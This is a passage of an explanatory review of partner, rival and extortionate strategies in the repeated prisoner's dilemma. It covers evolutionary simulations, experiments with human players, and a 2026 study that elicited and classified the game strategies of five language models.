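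TFT-ATFT is not always a best reply to itself. Suppose both players have just defected, and in the round before that, either both cooperated or a TFT-ATFT player exploited the opponent. The TFT-ATFT player cooperates next in both cases, and after that the earlier round is outside its two-round memory. The opponent therefore faces the same future in both cases, so the best reply must be the same. But an opponent who also plays TFT-ATFT would cooperate in the first case and defect in the second.

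CAPRI has a similar flaw. After a player breaks mutual cooperation, a CAPRI opponent punishes once, even if that opponent had defected two rounds earlier. Accepting the punishment would restore cooperation, but a player following CAPRI defects after this history. Someone learning to play against CAPRI would do better to accept the punishment, and would therefore end up with a slightly different strategy. Such histories are rare when mistakes are rare, so the flaw hardly affects CAPRI's average payoff.

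The learners' starting point is a bigger obstacle. A memory-one strategy always has a best reply that is also memory-one, so two players who begin with memory-one strategies and learn in this way will never discover a friendly rival that survives mistakes. The grouped populations did discover such strategies, but by trying new ones at random, about ten million in each run of a billion steps at r = 0.01.

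## Which class succeeds in populations and against people

Mistakes stop memory-one rivals from sustaining cooperation with their copies, so a population of memory-one players cannot have both full cooperation and the guarantee of never falling behind. In *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) argue that evolution leads to partners (in the strict sense) under some conditions and to rivals under others, although both classes make up a tiny fraction of all strategies.

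Randomly drawn strategies almost never meet the exact conditions for either class, so Hilbe and colleagues measured how often populations came within a set margin of them. They first studied players who react only to the opponent's last move, in an infinitely repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. With a margin of 0.1, about 10% of these strategies count as rivals and about 7% as partners. The simulated populations used these strategies more often than those percentages would predict.

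### How a strategy spreads

Each simulation starts with N players who always defect. One player then tries a new strategy, with cooperation probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. Everyone plays everyone else, and players tend to copy those with higher payoffs. This continues until the new strategy takes over the population or dies out, and then the next one appears. Each simulation tests ten million new strategies.

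Let D(j) be the average payoff of the newcomers minus that of the other players when there are j newcomers. The chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over is

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp[−s(D(1) + … + D(i))]), summed over i from 1 to N − 1.

The number s is the strength of selection. At s = 0 payoffs don't matter, and every newcomer has a chance of 1/N. The larger s is, the more a payoff advantage raises this chance.

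Hilbe and colleagues varied the ratio of benefit to cost from 1 to 4, the population size from 2 to 64, and the error rate. For memory-one strategies they also varied the average number of rounds from 1 to 1,000. Their default was a population of 50, a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and no errors, with 200 rounds and a selection strength of s = 10 in the memory-one simulations. They compared the results with s = 0 but did not otherwise vary the strength of selection.

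Partners did well when the benefit was high, the population large, the game long and errors rare. Rivals did well in small populations and short games. A higher benefit lets partners forgive more, so more strategies qualify as partners. Very short games leave no partners. With b = 3 and c = 1, for example, a memory-one strategy can be a strict partner only if the game lasts more than 1.5 rounds on average. Population size affects whether partners or rivals spread, but not which strategies belong to each class.

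The memory-one results depend on a loose definition of the two classes. An approximate partner had to earn at least 80% of R against its copy and meet the conditions on pCD, pDC and pDD. The paper says an approximate rival could earn at most 1.2 × P against its copy. Since P is 0 in the donation game, only strategies that never cooperate with their copy would meet that limit, so the simulations must have used a looser one. Both classifications depend heavily on the payoff against a copy, so the simulations are better evidence about when cooperation evolves than about the exact boundaries of the classes.

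### Why population size matters

Two strategies from the discussion of generosity and extortion illustrate the effect, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and w = 0. The extortioner with x = 3 is a rival, and the generous player with x = 2 is a strict partner. Two extortioners earn 1 point each per round, and two generous players earn 3 each. When an extortioner meets a generous player, each enforces a linear relation between their payoffs, and both relations hold only when the extortioner earns 2.2 points per round and the generous player earns 1.4.

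In a population of one extortioner and one generous player, the extortioner earns 2.2 and the generous player earns 1.4. In a population of nine extortioners and one generous player, the generous player still averages 1.4. Each extortioner earns 2.2 against the generous player but only 1 against each of the other eight extortioners, so it averages (2.2 + 8 × 1)/9 = 1.13. The generous player therefore has the highest average payoff in the population, even though it loses all nine of its matches.

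The table gives the chance that a single newcomer takes over, from the formula above with s = 1.

| Population size N | Chance by luck alone | One generous player among extortioners | One extortioner among generous players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 25% | 28% | 19% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 0.5% |

In a population of two, a player's only opponent is also its only competitor, so lowering the opponent's payoff helps as much as raising its own. A player who exploits one opponent in a population of ten lowers the average payoff of the others only slightly, and what it earns with players using the same strategy matters much more.

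Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that win-stay, lose-shift always earns more than an extortioner with slope x in the donation game once the population has more than 1 + x members. When they let all memory-one strategies compete, extortion did better than chance only in populations of up to about ten. In larger populations, players increasingly used strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift, and average payoffs rose.

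### How generous a successful strategy can be

Stewart and Plotkin asked which strategies can hold a population once they have taken it over. They call a strategy robust if no newcomer's chance of replacing it is above 1/N. When selection is weak (s close to 0), a resident strategy Y is robust against a newcomer X if

π(X, X)(N − 2) + π(X, Y)(2N − 1) ≤ π(Y, X)(N + 1) + 2π(Y, Y)(N − 2).

Suppose the residents earn R with each other. The newcomers that are hardest to resist then also earn R with their copies, and the condition becomes

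(N + 1) × resident's loss ≤ (2N − 1) × newcomer's loss,

where both losses are measured from R in a match between the two. A generous zero-determinant player loses exactly x times as much as its opponent, so it is robust if x is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1). The limit is 1.73 for a population of 10 and 1.97 for a population of 100, and it approaches 2 as the population grows. The generous player in the table above, with x = 2, is therefore slightly too generous for a population of any size, although it resists extortioners well.

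The condition also identifies partners that protect themselves badly, such as the altered Forgiver with pDD = 0.99. When it plays always defect with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earns only 0.50 and always defect earns 2.99. In a population of 100, the left side of the full condition is about 693 and the right side about 639, so a defector's chance of taking over is greater than 1/100, even though two defectors earn only 1 point each when they play each other.

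This seems to conflict with the review by Hilbe and colleagues, which cites a later proof by Stewart and Plotkin that every partner is robust in the limit of large populations. Both results can hold because they assume different strengths of selection. If selection has a fixed strength and the population is very large, a newcomer that earns less than R against a partner almost always dies out while it is rare. If selection is very weak, the newcomer can survive this phase by chance, and its payoff once it is common then matters too. A strict partner therefore may not be safe in every population. In the donation game, for example, win-stay, lose-shift is a strict partner, but Stewart and Plotkin found that it isn't robust under weak selection.

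They also ran simulations with b = 3 and c = 1. In a thousand populations of 100 players that began with extortionate strategies and allowed only zero-determinant newcomers, the average baseline rose from P towards R, so the populations moved from extortion to generosity. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, all but the smallest populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. That ratio is large partly because the set of robust generous strategies is so small. Populations also spent much more time than expected near win-stay, lose-shift, so generous strategies are not the only successful partners.

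### Why extortion does not last

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, studied the same problem with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their main example is an equaliser, with probabilities (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), that holds every opponent to 2 points a round. Against win-stay, lose-shift it earns 2.45, so it wins the match. But it also holds its own copies to 2, while two players who use win-stay, lose-shift earn 3. If a share z of the population uses the equaliser, the average payoffs are

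- for the equaliser, 2z + 2.45(1 − z);
- for win-stay, lose-shift, 2z + 3(1 − z).

Win-stay, lose-shift is ahead for every value of z. In simulations with 1,024 players, it drove the equaliser to extinction, even though the equaliser has the higher expected payoff whenever the two play each other.

Extortioners are worse off, because they earn only 1 point a round with each other. Cooperators earn more than that against extortioners, so they can always invade a population of them.

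The weakness disappears if a strategy can recognise its own kind. Adami and Hintze considered an equaliser that cooperates with players who carry the same tag. It drives out always defect if it starts with more than 20% of the population. If its opponents can also recognise each other, and cooperate among themselves while defecting against the equaliser, it must start with more than 69%. The advantage may not last, because other players can learn to imitate the tag.

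Extortion can nevertheless help cooperation start. In a population of defectors, an extortioner earns the same as the others, so its strategy can spread by chance. Once extortioners are common, win-stay, lose-shift can take over, which it could hardly do among defectors. Hilbe and colleagues found that populations with only always defect and win-stay, lose-shift mostly remained in defection. When they added either extortioners or tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift succeeded in large enough populations.

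Extortion can also last if extortioners never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts with 25 symbionts each, and hosts played only symbionts. When both species evolved at the same speed, everyone ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, the hosts evolved to extort them and ended up with more than 90% of the surplus from cooperation. The slower species benefited because the faster one adapted to its strategy as if that strategy were fixed.

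### No strategy is safe forever

Another strategy can still replace a robust one by chance. For example, when nobody makes mistakes, always-cooperate can replace tit-for-tat this way, and defectors can then replace always-cooperate.

A population of defectors can also be invaded, in two steps. Suspicious tit-for-tat earns the same there as always defect, so it can spread by luck. Ordinary tit-for-tat can then invade, because it and suspicious tit-for-tat take turns defecting and each average 2.5 points a round, while two suspicious players earn 1 each. According to Hilbe and colleagues, work by García, van Veelen and others shows that such stepping-stone invasions are always possible unless players sometimes make mistakes. Mistakes can make a strategy stable because they create small differences in payoff between strategies that would otherwise behave identically.

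This objection rules out the claim that evolution settles permanently on a partner or a rival. The simulations support the weaker claim that populations spend much of their time near one class or the other but keep moving between cooperation and defection. How long each period of cooperation or defection lasts depends on which new strategies appear and how often. For instance, simulations that draw every probability at random almost never produce exactly tit-for-tat or always-cooperate, so a population whose players know a few simple rules might evolve differently. In large populations, the later proof by Stewart and Plotkin also allows a third group of robust strategies, whose players take turns exploiting each other.

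### People against extortionate and generous programs

An extortionate program with a fixed strategy doesn't have to play copies of itself when it plays people, so it avoids extortion's main evolutionary weakness. It only has to get people to cooperate. In the 2014 experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. They didn't know that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. Each point in the usual payoffs was worth ten cents, so a round paid €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 or €0.

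| Program | Slope x | pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD | Students | Program's points per round | Expected points if students always cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3 | 0.692, 0, 0.538, 0 | 16 | 1.92 | 3.73 |
| Mild extortion | 1.5 | 0.857, 0, 0.786, 0 | 14 | 2.08 | 3.31 |
| Mild generosity | 1.5 | 1, 0.077, 1, 0.154 | 14 | 2.35 | 3.00 |
| Strong generosity | 3 | 1, 0.182, 1, 0.364 | 16 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

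On average, the extortionate programs earned more than their student opponents, and the generous programs earned less than theirs. Yet the generous programs earned 18% more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds against the generous programs and only 34.2% against the extortionate ones. The gap widened during the game, as cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortionate programs rose only from 30.3% to 39.7%, an increase that could have been due to chance.

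Against the strong extortioner, a drop of ten percentage points in a student's cooperation rate cost the student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusal to cooperate as punishment. Against a generous program, full cooperation gives a student the highest payoff and the same payoff as the program, but against an extortioner the student's highest payoff comes with the most unequal result. More than half of the students said in a questionnaire that equality had influenced their decisions.

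Simple reciprocity could explain much of the gap, even if students had no concern for equality. Over the whole experiment, students cooperated in 81.1% of the rounds after the program had cooperated, and in 22.0% after it had defected. In a long game, a player with these two probabilities would cooperate in about 37% of the rounds against the extortionate programs and 63% against the generous ones, which is most of the observed difference. The calculation probably overstates the role of reciprocity, because the two rates combine students who faced very different programs. But it shows that people need not detect extortion to resist it, because an extortioner defects often and many people defect in response.

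### Longer games against a known machine

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that 60 rounds were too few for people to learn how a randomising opponent behaves, and that people care less about fairness when they know they are playing a machine. They used the two strong programs from the earlier experiment and the same payoffs in points. Each of their 256 students played one of the programs for either 60 or 500 rounds, and only some knew that the opponent was a computer. There were 32 students in each of the eight combinations of program, game length and knowledge of the opponent.

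| Length and information | Which program earned more |
|---|---|
| 60 rounds, not told | Generous |
| 60 rounds, told | No significant difference |
| 500 rounds, not told | Generous |
| 500 rounds, told | Extortionate |

In the long games with informed students, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. The students cooperated about equally often with both, in 68.4% of rounds against the extortioner and 64.5% against the generous program. Against the extortioner, the students' cooperation rose from 56.3% in the first hundred rounds to 75.7% in the last hundred. In the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13 points, more than mutual cooperation would have given it.

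In both experiments, which program earned more depended on how often people cooperated with each. Against a person who cooperates at random with a fixed probability, the strong extortioner earns more than the strong generous program whatever that probability is, so the generous program can earn more only by attracting more cooperation. In the 2014 experiment, people cooperated with extortion in 34.2% of rounds on average and with generosity in 67.7%, and at those rates the expected payoffs are 2.11 for extortion and 2.45 for generosity. Extortion would have matched generosity's payoff if people had cooperated with it in about 46% of rounds. In the long games with informed students, they cooperated with it far more often than that.

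Students needed both a long game and information about the computer to cooperate as much with the extortioner as with the generous program. Those who played 500 rounds without knowing about the computer did not learn to cooperate with the extortioner. Informed students who played only 60 rounds still cooperated more with the generous program, although the two programs earned about the same. Hilbe and colleagues write in their review that informed participants cooperated equally in all treatments, but Wang and colleagues found this only in the long games.

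The study leaves open whether people would react the same way to a person known to follow a fixed strategy, so it doesn't show whether they gave up resisting because the opponent was a machine or because they knew resistance couldn't change its behaviour.

### When people themselves can extort

People can also choose to extort each other. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played 49 rounds against each other rather than against programs. In some pairs, one player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner. In others, either player could win it, and the rest had no bonus.

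| | No bonus | Bonus for one player | Bonus for either player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a player cooperated | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Average payoff per round, without bonus | €0.231 | €0.189 | €0.190 |

The €10 bonus was large compared with earnings from the game, since a player who averaged €0.19 a round earned only about €9.30 in 49 rounds. When only one player in a pair could win it, 10 of the 18 eligible players did. Players whose results resembled extortion earned less from the game than players in the pairs without a bonus whose results resembled generosity, and came out ahead only once the €10 was added. Their partners often defected in response, but this didn't make the players whose results resembled extortion more cooperative. When only one player could win the bonus, these players became less willing to return cooperation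 towards the end.

The bonus had a similar effect to a very small population, because it made a player's success depend on outscoring one particular opponent. The evidence that these players used extortion in the technical sense is weaker. Becks and Milinski selected players whose results fitted their criteria, and then tested whether the payoffs of these players and their partners followed the expected pattern. Selecting players this way makes a fit more likely. They also say that they couldn't formally prove strict extortion where both players could win the bonus.

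Extortion also made partners less willing to play with the same person again. On a scale from 1 ("I would very much like to") to 7 ("not at all"), partners of generous players gave an average answer of 2.0. Partners of extortioners gave 5.1 when only the extortioner could win the bonus.

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other in repeated social dilemmas even without such a bonus. These attempts succeeded only in games where extortionate strategies are part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, they only made cooperation break down.

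## Classifying language models by their answers to each situation

The experiments with people recorded only how participants reacted to the opponents they met. With a language model, a researcher can instead describe each possible outcome of the last round and ask for the next move. The answers form an elicited strategy, and the researcher can use the conditions for partners and rivals to predict how it would fare against any opponent. Pal and colleagues did this for five models: Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google DeepMind, GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta.

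Pal and colleagues posted their study as a preprint on 14 January 2026, and no journal version seems to have followed. The four companies have since replaced all five models, and nobody appears to have repeated the questions with newer ones. Two later studies cover the same game with other methods. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), strategies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other recent models compete in a tournament of 75 strategies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes games between language models and 13 fixed opponents, such as tit-for-tat. Neither team asked a model for its move after each possible outcome, so the results below describe only the five older models.

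### From fifty answers to a strategy

The prompt tells the model that it is interacting with "another agent" over several rounds, and that both choose between two options, L and R. L stands for cooperation and R for defection, but the prompt avoids these words and the rest of the game's usual vocabulary. It lists the points for each combination of moves, using the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and explains that the final reward is the total over all rounds. It then describes the last round, for example that the model chose L and got 0 points, while the other agent chose R and got 5. The model must answer with a single letter and no explanation.

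This prompt has five versions, one for the opening round and one for each outcome of the previous round. Pal and colleagues sent each version to each model 50 times, so the baseline experiment took 250 calls per model. They treated the share of L answers as the probability of cooperation. For example, if a model answered L in 27 of the 50 calls in which it had just defected while the other agent cooperated, its pDC is 0.54.

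They also chose settings that make the output nearly deterministic. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to 0 for four of the models. For GPT-5, they list only a fixed random seed and high reasoning effort, with no temperature.

A control experiment described the same choice as a single encounter with no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in it, and Gemini cooperated in 8 of 50 calls. In the opening round of the repeated game, those three always cooperated and Gemini cooperated in 41 of 50 calls, so these four models clearly responded to the prospect of further rounds. Llama answered L every time in both the control and the opening round. L always stood for cooperation, so the control can't show whether Llama chose it to cooperate or because it preferred the letter L or the option listed first in the prompt. But Llama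 often answered R after the other agent had defected, so such a preference could explain only part of its behaviour.

### The five baseline strategies

The table gives each elicited strategy and the landmark that Pal and colleagues considered closest to it. The last column adds what an opponent who always defects would earn per round against that strategy at w = 0.

| Model | p0 | pCC | pCD | pDC | pDD | Closest landmark | Always defect earns |
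|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Forgiver | 3.00 |
| Gemini | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | Forgiver | 3.00 |
| Llama | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous tit-for-tat | 2.72 |

Only Claude and GPT-4o match their landmarks exactly. How the other models' strategies are classified depends on how their values are rounded. Pal and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 but applied it "flexibly". If they had applied it strictly, they would have classified Gemini's strategy as a version of grim trigger, because its pDD was 0.42.

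The partner test uses the probabilities themselves, not these names. When Pal and colleagues ran it against the 32 deterministic opponents, all five strategies were partners in the weak sense at w = 0. GPT-4o's strategy was also a rival, as grim trigger always is in the endless game. At w = 0.01, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies were still partners.

The conditions ⅔ pDC ≤ 1 − pCD and pDD ≤ 1 − pCD explain both results.

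| Model | ⅔ pDC | pDD | 1 − pCD | Partner at w = 0 | Partner at w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | Weak sense only | No |
| Gemini | 0.01 | 0.42 | 1 | Strict sense, in the long run | No |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1 | Strict sense | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 | Weak sense only | No |
| Llama | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.74 | Strict sense | Yes |

Claude's and GPT-5's strategies lie exactly on the boundary because they always cooperate after mutual defection. At w = 0, an unconditional defector earns as much against them as a cooperator does. At w = 0.01, it earns 3.01 points per round, which adds up to about one point more than full cooperation over a 100-round game.

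Gemini's strategy fails at w = 0.01 for a different reason. It opens with defection in 18% of games, so two copies miss mutual cooperation in the first round about a third of the time. They always reach it eventually, so the delay doesn't lower their average score in the endless game. At w = 0.01, the copies average 2.96 points a round, while the best reply, win-stay, lose-shift, earns 2.98. The strategy is therefore neither a partner nor a Nash equilibrium strategy, although no opponent earns more than 3 against it. Glynatsi and colleagues require that a partner never defects first, so their definition would exclude the strategy even at w = 0.

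The baseline prompt mentions only "several rounds", so Pal and colleagues had to choose the value of w for the test. They also tested the same five strategies at higher values. GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies remain partners at w = 0.1, but only GPT-4o's does at w = 0.2, or five rounds on average. Five rounds is at least as natural a reading of "several" as infinitely many, so the finding that all five models are partners depends heavily on treating the game as endless.

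### What the near-miss percentage measures

When a strategy isn't a Nash equilibrium strategy, Pal and colleagues measure how close it comes by drawing a million memory-one opponents at random and counting how many earn more against the strategy than a copy of it does. In the baseline experiment at w = 0.01, 2.01% of opponents earn more than the copy against Claude's strategy, 0.82% against GPT-5's and less than 0.01% against Gemini's.

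For Claude's strategy, Forgiver, we can calculate the share directly. An opponent who exploits it gains 2 points compared with mutual cooperation. In the next round Forgiver defects, and the opponent loses 3 points by cooperating or 2 by defecting. If the opponent cooperates in that round with probability o, the expected loss is 2 + o, and the round takes place with probability 1 − w. Exploiting Forgiver therefore pays if

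2 > (1 − w)(2 + o), or o < 2w/(1 − w).

For a random opponent, o is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the share of opponents who profit is 2w/(1 − w). This gives 2.0% at w = 0.01, 22.2% at w = 0.1 and 50% at w = 0.2, very close to the percentages in the study. When w is at least 1/3, every random opponent profits.

The percentage thus measures how many opponents profit, but not how much they gain. Always defect earns 3.01 points a round against both Claude's and GPT-5's strategies at w = 0.01, although Claude's percentage is more than twice GPT-5's. A strategy with p0 = pCC = 1 has a percentage of 100% whenever it violates both partner conditions, however narrowly. Llama's baseline strategy violates both at w = 0.2, where always defect earns 3.09 points a round against it. Always cooperate also has a percentage of 100%, but always defect earns 5 points a round against it.

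A tiny percentage also doesn't mean that a strategy is nearly a partner, because mutual defection can be close to a Nash equilibrium too. In one of the payoff experiments described below, Gemini opened with cooperation in only 5 of 50 calls. Two copies of the resulting strategy start with mutual cooperation in 1% of games, yet fewer than 0.01% of random opponents do better against it than a copy does.

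### When the prompt states the stopping probability

In a second set of experiments, Pal and colleagues added the sentence "After each round the interaction ends with probability" followed by a value of w, which was 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. A partner strategy must be less forgiving when w is higher. If its pCD is 0, its pDD can be at most (1 − 2w)/(1 − w).

| w in the prompt | Highest pDD for a partner with pCD = 0 | Claude's pDD | GPT-5's pDD | Llama's pDD |
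|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |

Claude's answers matched Forgiver at every value of w, so its strategy was never a partner in these experiments. GPT-5 became less forgiving, especially at w = 0.5, where its pDC was 0.18, down from 0.86 at w = 0.01. Theory predicts a change in this direction, but GPT-5's pDD was always above the limit.

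Llama's strategy was a partner at all four values of w because it was grim trigger, or nearly so. It didn't adapt to the length of the game. Mentioning a stopping probability of 0.01 lowered its pDC from 0.98 to 0 and its pDD from 0.56 to 0, although its baseline strategy would also have been a partner at that w. Raising w further to 0.5 changed almost nothing. At w = 0.5 even grim trigger barely qualifies as a partner, and a single cooperative answer after mutual defection would have disqualified Llama.

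For Gemini and GPT-4o, the study's supplementary tables of raw counts and estimated strategies give different numbers for the same experiments. The counts printed with the tournament results match the table of estimated strategies. Precise claims about how these two models changed with w may therefore be wrong. With either set of numbers, though, GPT-4o's strategy is a partner at every w except 0.5, and Gemini's never is, because it sometimes defects in the first round.

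A model can thus respond to the length of the game without being a partner. Pal and colleagues consider Gemini's and GPT-5's changes the most consistent with theory, but neither model produced a Nash equilibrium strategy at any stated w. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models cooperated at high rates but hardly responded to the chance of another round, which strongly affects people. GPT-5's answers at w = 0.5 are an exception to that pattern. In an experiment by Akata and colleagues, the older GPT-4 defected in every round once told of even a very small stopping probability. Pal and colleagues note that none of the five newer models reacted this way.

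### Raising the cost of cooperation

In the third set of experiments, Pal and colleagues changed the payoffs. Mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points, and mutual defection gave each player x points. A player who defected on a cooperator got 10 + x, and the cooperator got nothing. This is the donation game with a benefit of 10 and a cost of x, except that each player also receives x points in every round. They tried every whole number from 0 to 10 for x. Only the values from 1 to 9 give a prisoner's dilemma, because at x = 0 a player gains nothing by defecting, and at x = 10 mutual cooperation gives the same payoff as mutual defection.

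With these payoffs, the partner conditions at w = 0 become

x · pDC ≤ 10(1 − pCD) and x · pDD ≤ (10 − x)(1 − pCD), with pCD below 1.

For Forgiver, the second condition becomes x ≤ 10 − x, so it is a partner only up to x = 5. Claude gave the same answers as Forgiver at all nine values of x, and its strategy stopped being a partner between x = 5 and x = 6, as the formula predicts. At w = 0.01, it stopped being a partner between x = 4 and x = 5. In both cases, the classification changed only because the payoffs did.

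| Model | Values of x with a partner strategy at w = 0 | Answers from x = 1 to x = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 to 5 | Always Forgiver |
| Gemini | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | p0 fell from 0.92 to 0.10, and pDD from 0.72 to 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 to 8 | pDD fell from 0.94 to 0.10 at x = 2 and never rose above that again |
| GPT-5 | 1 to 6 | pDC fell from 0.64 to 0.22, and pDD from 0.98 to 0.48 |
| Llama | 1, 2, 4 and 5 | pCD varied between 0.10 and 0.86 without a steady trend |

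Most models cooperated less when cooperating meant giving up more points, again as theory predicts. GPT-4o kept the partner label longest because it almost stopped cooperating after mutual defection. Llama's strategy was a partner at x = 1 even though it cooperated after 86% of the rounds in which it was exploited, because an opponent gained only 1 point by exploiting it and lost at least 9 each time Llama later failed to cooperate. At x = 3 its pCD was 0.60, and its pDD of 1 was then too high for a partner.

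Gemini's gap at x = 4 results from a single answer. At x = 4 it never cooperated in the 50 calls about mutual defection, so two copies that don't both open with cooperation defect forever, and the strategy isn't a partner. At x = 5 it cooperated in one of the 50 calls, which gives a pDD of 0.02. Two copies then return to cooperation after about 2,600 rounds, which is soon enough for the strategy to count as a partner because the game is endless.

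### Two rounds of memory

Pal and colleagues also asked the models for a move after each possible outcome of the last two rounds. This gives 21 situations: one for the opening round, four for the second, and 16 for later rounds. They classified the strategies at a stopping probability of 10⁻¹⁰, at which the game is practically endless. The strategies of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were partners, while those of Gemini and Llama were neither Nash equilibrium strategies nor rivals.

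A second round of memory made Claude's strategy much safer. With one round, it cooperated every second round against an unconditional defector. With two, it defected twice before cooperating again, repeating the moves C, D, D. This lowers the defector's average from 3 points a round to 2.33. An opponent who exploits the strategy once and then accepts a round of punishment gains 2 points and loses 3. Every pattern of defection earns less in the long run than steady cooperation, so this strategy is a partner in the strict sense. GPT-5's answers also limit an unconditional defector to about 2.33 points a round.

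By contrast, Llama's strategy cooperated after every kind of mutual defection, and also when the opponent had exploited it after a round of mutual defection. Against an unconditional defector, it settles into a repeating cycle of C, C, D, which gives the defector 5, 5 and 1 points, an average of 3.67. Against Llama's baseline strategy, the same opponent averaged 2.72.

Gemini again opened with defection in some calls, but this time it almost never recovered from a bad start, and it never cooperated after two rounds of mutual defection. Two copies of Gemini are therefore very likely to defect permanently if they don't both cooperate at the start, and they average about 2.6 points a round in the endless game.

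An elicited strategy can contain moves that would never matter in play. For example, Claude defected after a round of mutual cooperation if the other agent had exploited it in the round before. But Claude always defected right after being exploited, so this situation can't arise unless Claude departs from its own strategy by mistake.

The two-round results are more uncertain because the prompt printed in the study uses the same symbol for both players' points in the last round. This may be only a misprint. If the models received the prompt with this error, however, it showed both players earning the same points even when only one had defected.

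### How secure are the labels?

A partner must always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and no finite number of calls can prove that a model does. Pal and colleagues give a Wilson interval for each estimate, which is a range of probabilities reasonably compatible with the observed count. If all 50 answers are cooperative, the interval is 0.93 to 1. A model whose true probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation (pCC) is 0.97 would still give 50 cooperative answers in a row about 22% of the time.

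Such a small difference can greatly reduce payoffs. If pCC were 0.97 and the other responses were exact, the long-run payoff between two copies would fall from 3 points a round to 1 for grim trigger, 2.5 for Forgiver and 2.87 for win-stay, lose-shift. As with single mistakes, the loss depends on how well the copies recover. None of the three would then be a partner, since each would earn less than R against its copy. Grim trigger also loses heavily in games that end. At w = 0.01, two copies with a pCC of 0.97 average 1.30 points a round.

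The other experiments provide more evidence on pCC. Across the baseline, the four stopping probabilities and the nine values of x, Claude, GPT-4o and Llama each cooperated in all 700 calls about mutual cooperation. If we treat these as answers to a single question, the interval for pCC narrows to between 0.994 and 1. This makes a pCC of 0.97 implausible for the three models, but even 0.995 would reduce the average between two copies of grim trigger to 2.01 at w = 0.01. More calls can make it likely that a model answers almost as a partner would, but for grim trigger that doesn't guarantee nearly full cooperation.

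Llama's baseline strategy may also forgive too often to be a partner. With its other responses fixed, it is a partner at w = 0 only if its pCD is at most about 0.35. The estimate is 0.26, but the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.40. At 0.40, an opponent who defects once, waits for cooperation to resume and then defects again would earn 3.06 points a round.

The finding that Claude's and GPT-5's strategies are not partners at w = 0.01 is no more secure. Each model cooperated in all 50 calls about mutual defection, so its estimated pDD is 1, above the limit of 0.99. If either had defected in one of those calls, its estimate would have been 0.98 and its strategy would have counted as a partner. One different answer from each model would therefore have raised the number of partners from two of the five to four. The evidence that Gemini's strategy is not a partner at this w is stronger, because Gemini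 opened with defection in 9 of 50 calls.

All these intervals assume that the 50 calls are independent samples. This is doubtful near temperature 0, where a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so 50 identical answers may be little more informative than one. Where answers did vary, as in Llama's 28 cooperative answers out of 50 after mutual defection, the variation may come from small numerical differences between runs or, in models that reason before they answer, from differences in the reasoning. A frequency of 0.56 could then mean that the two options were almost tied, rather than that the model would randomise in these proportions in a real game.

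The counts seem to be repeatable when the prompt is identical. The experiments with one and two rounds of memory used the same prompt for the opening round. Gemini cooperated in 41 of 50 calls with one round of memory and 45 of 50 with two, a difference that chance could easily produce. The other four models cooperated every time in both experiments.

### How surprising is it that the models are partners?

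Pal and colleagues call it curious that language models play partner, rival and Nash equilibrium strategies, since these classes have "measure zero" among memory-one strategies. A strategy with randomly drawn probabilities has no chance of belonging to any of them.

But at nearly deterministic settings, these models mostly either always or never cooperated in a given situation. A better comparison than randomly drawn probabilities is therefore the 16 deterministic rules for responding to the last round. If the player opens with cooperation, four of the 16 are partners in the weak sense at w = 0: tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift. Choosing each response by coin toss would therefore produce a partner strategy a quarter of the time.

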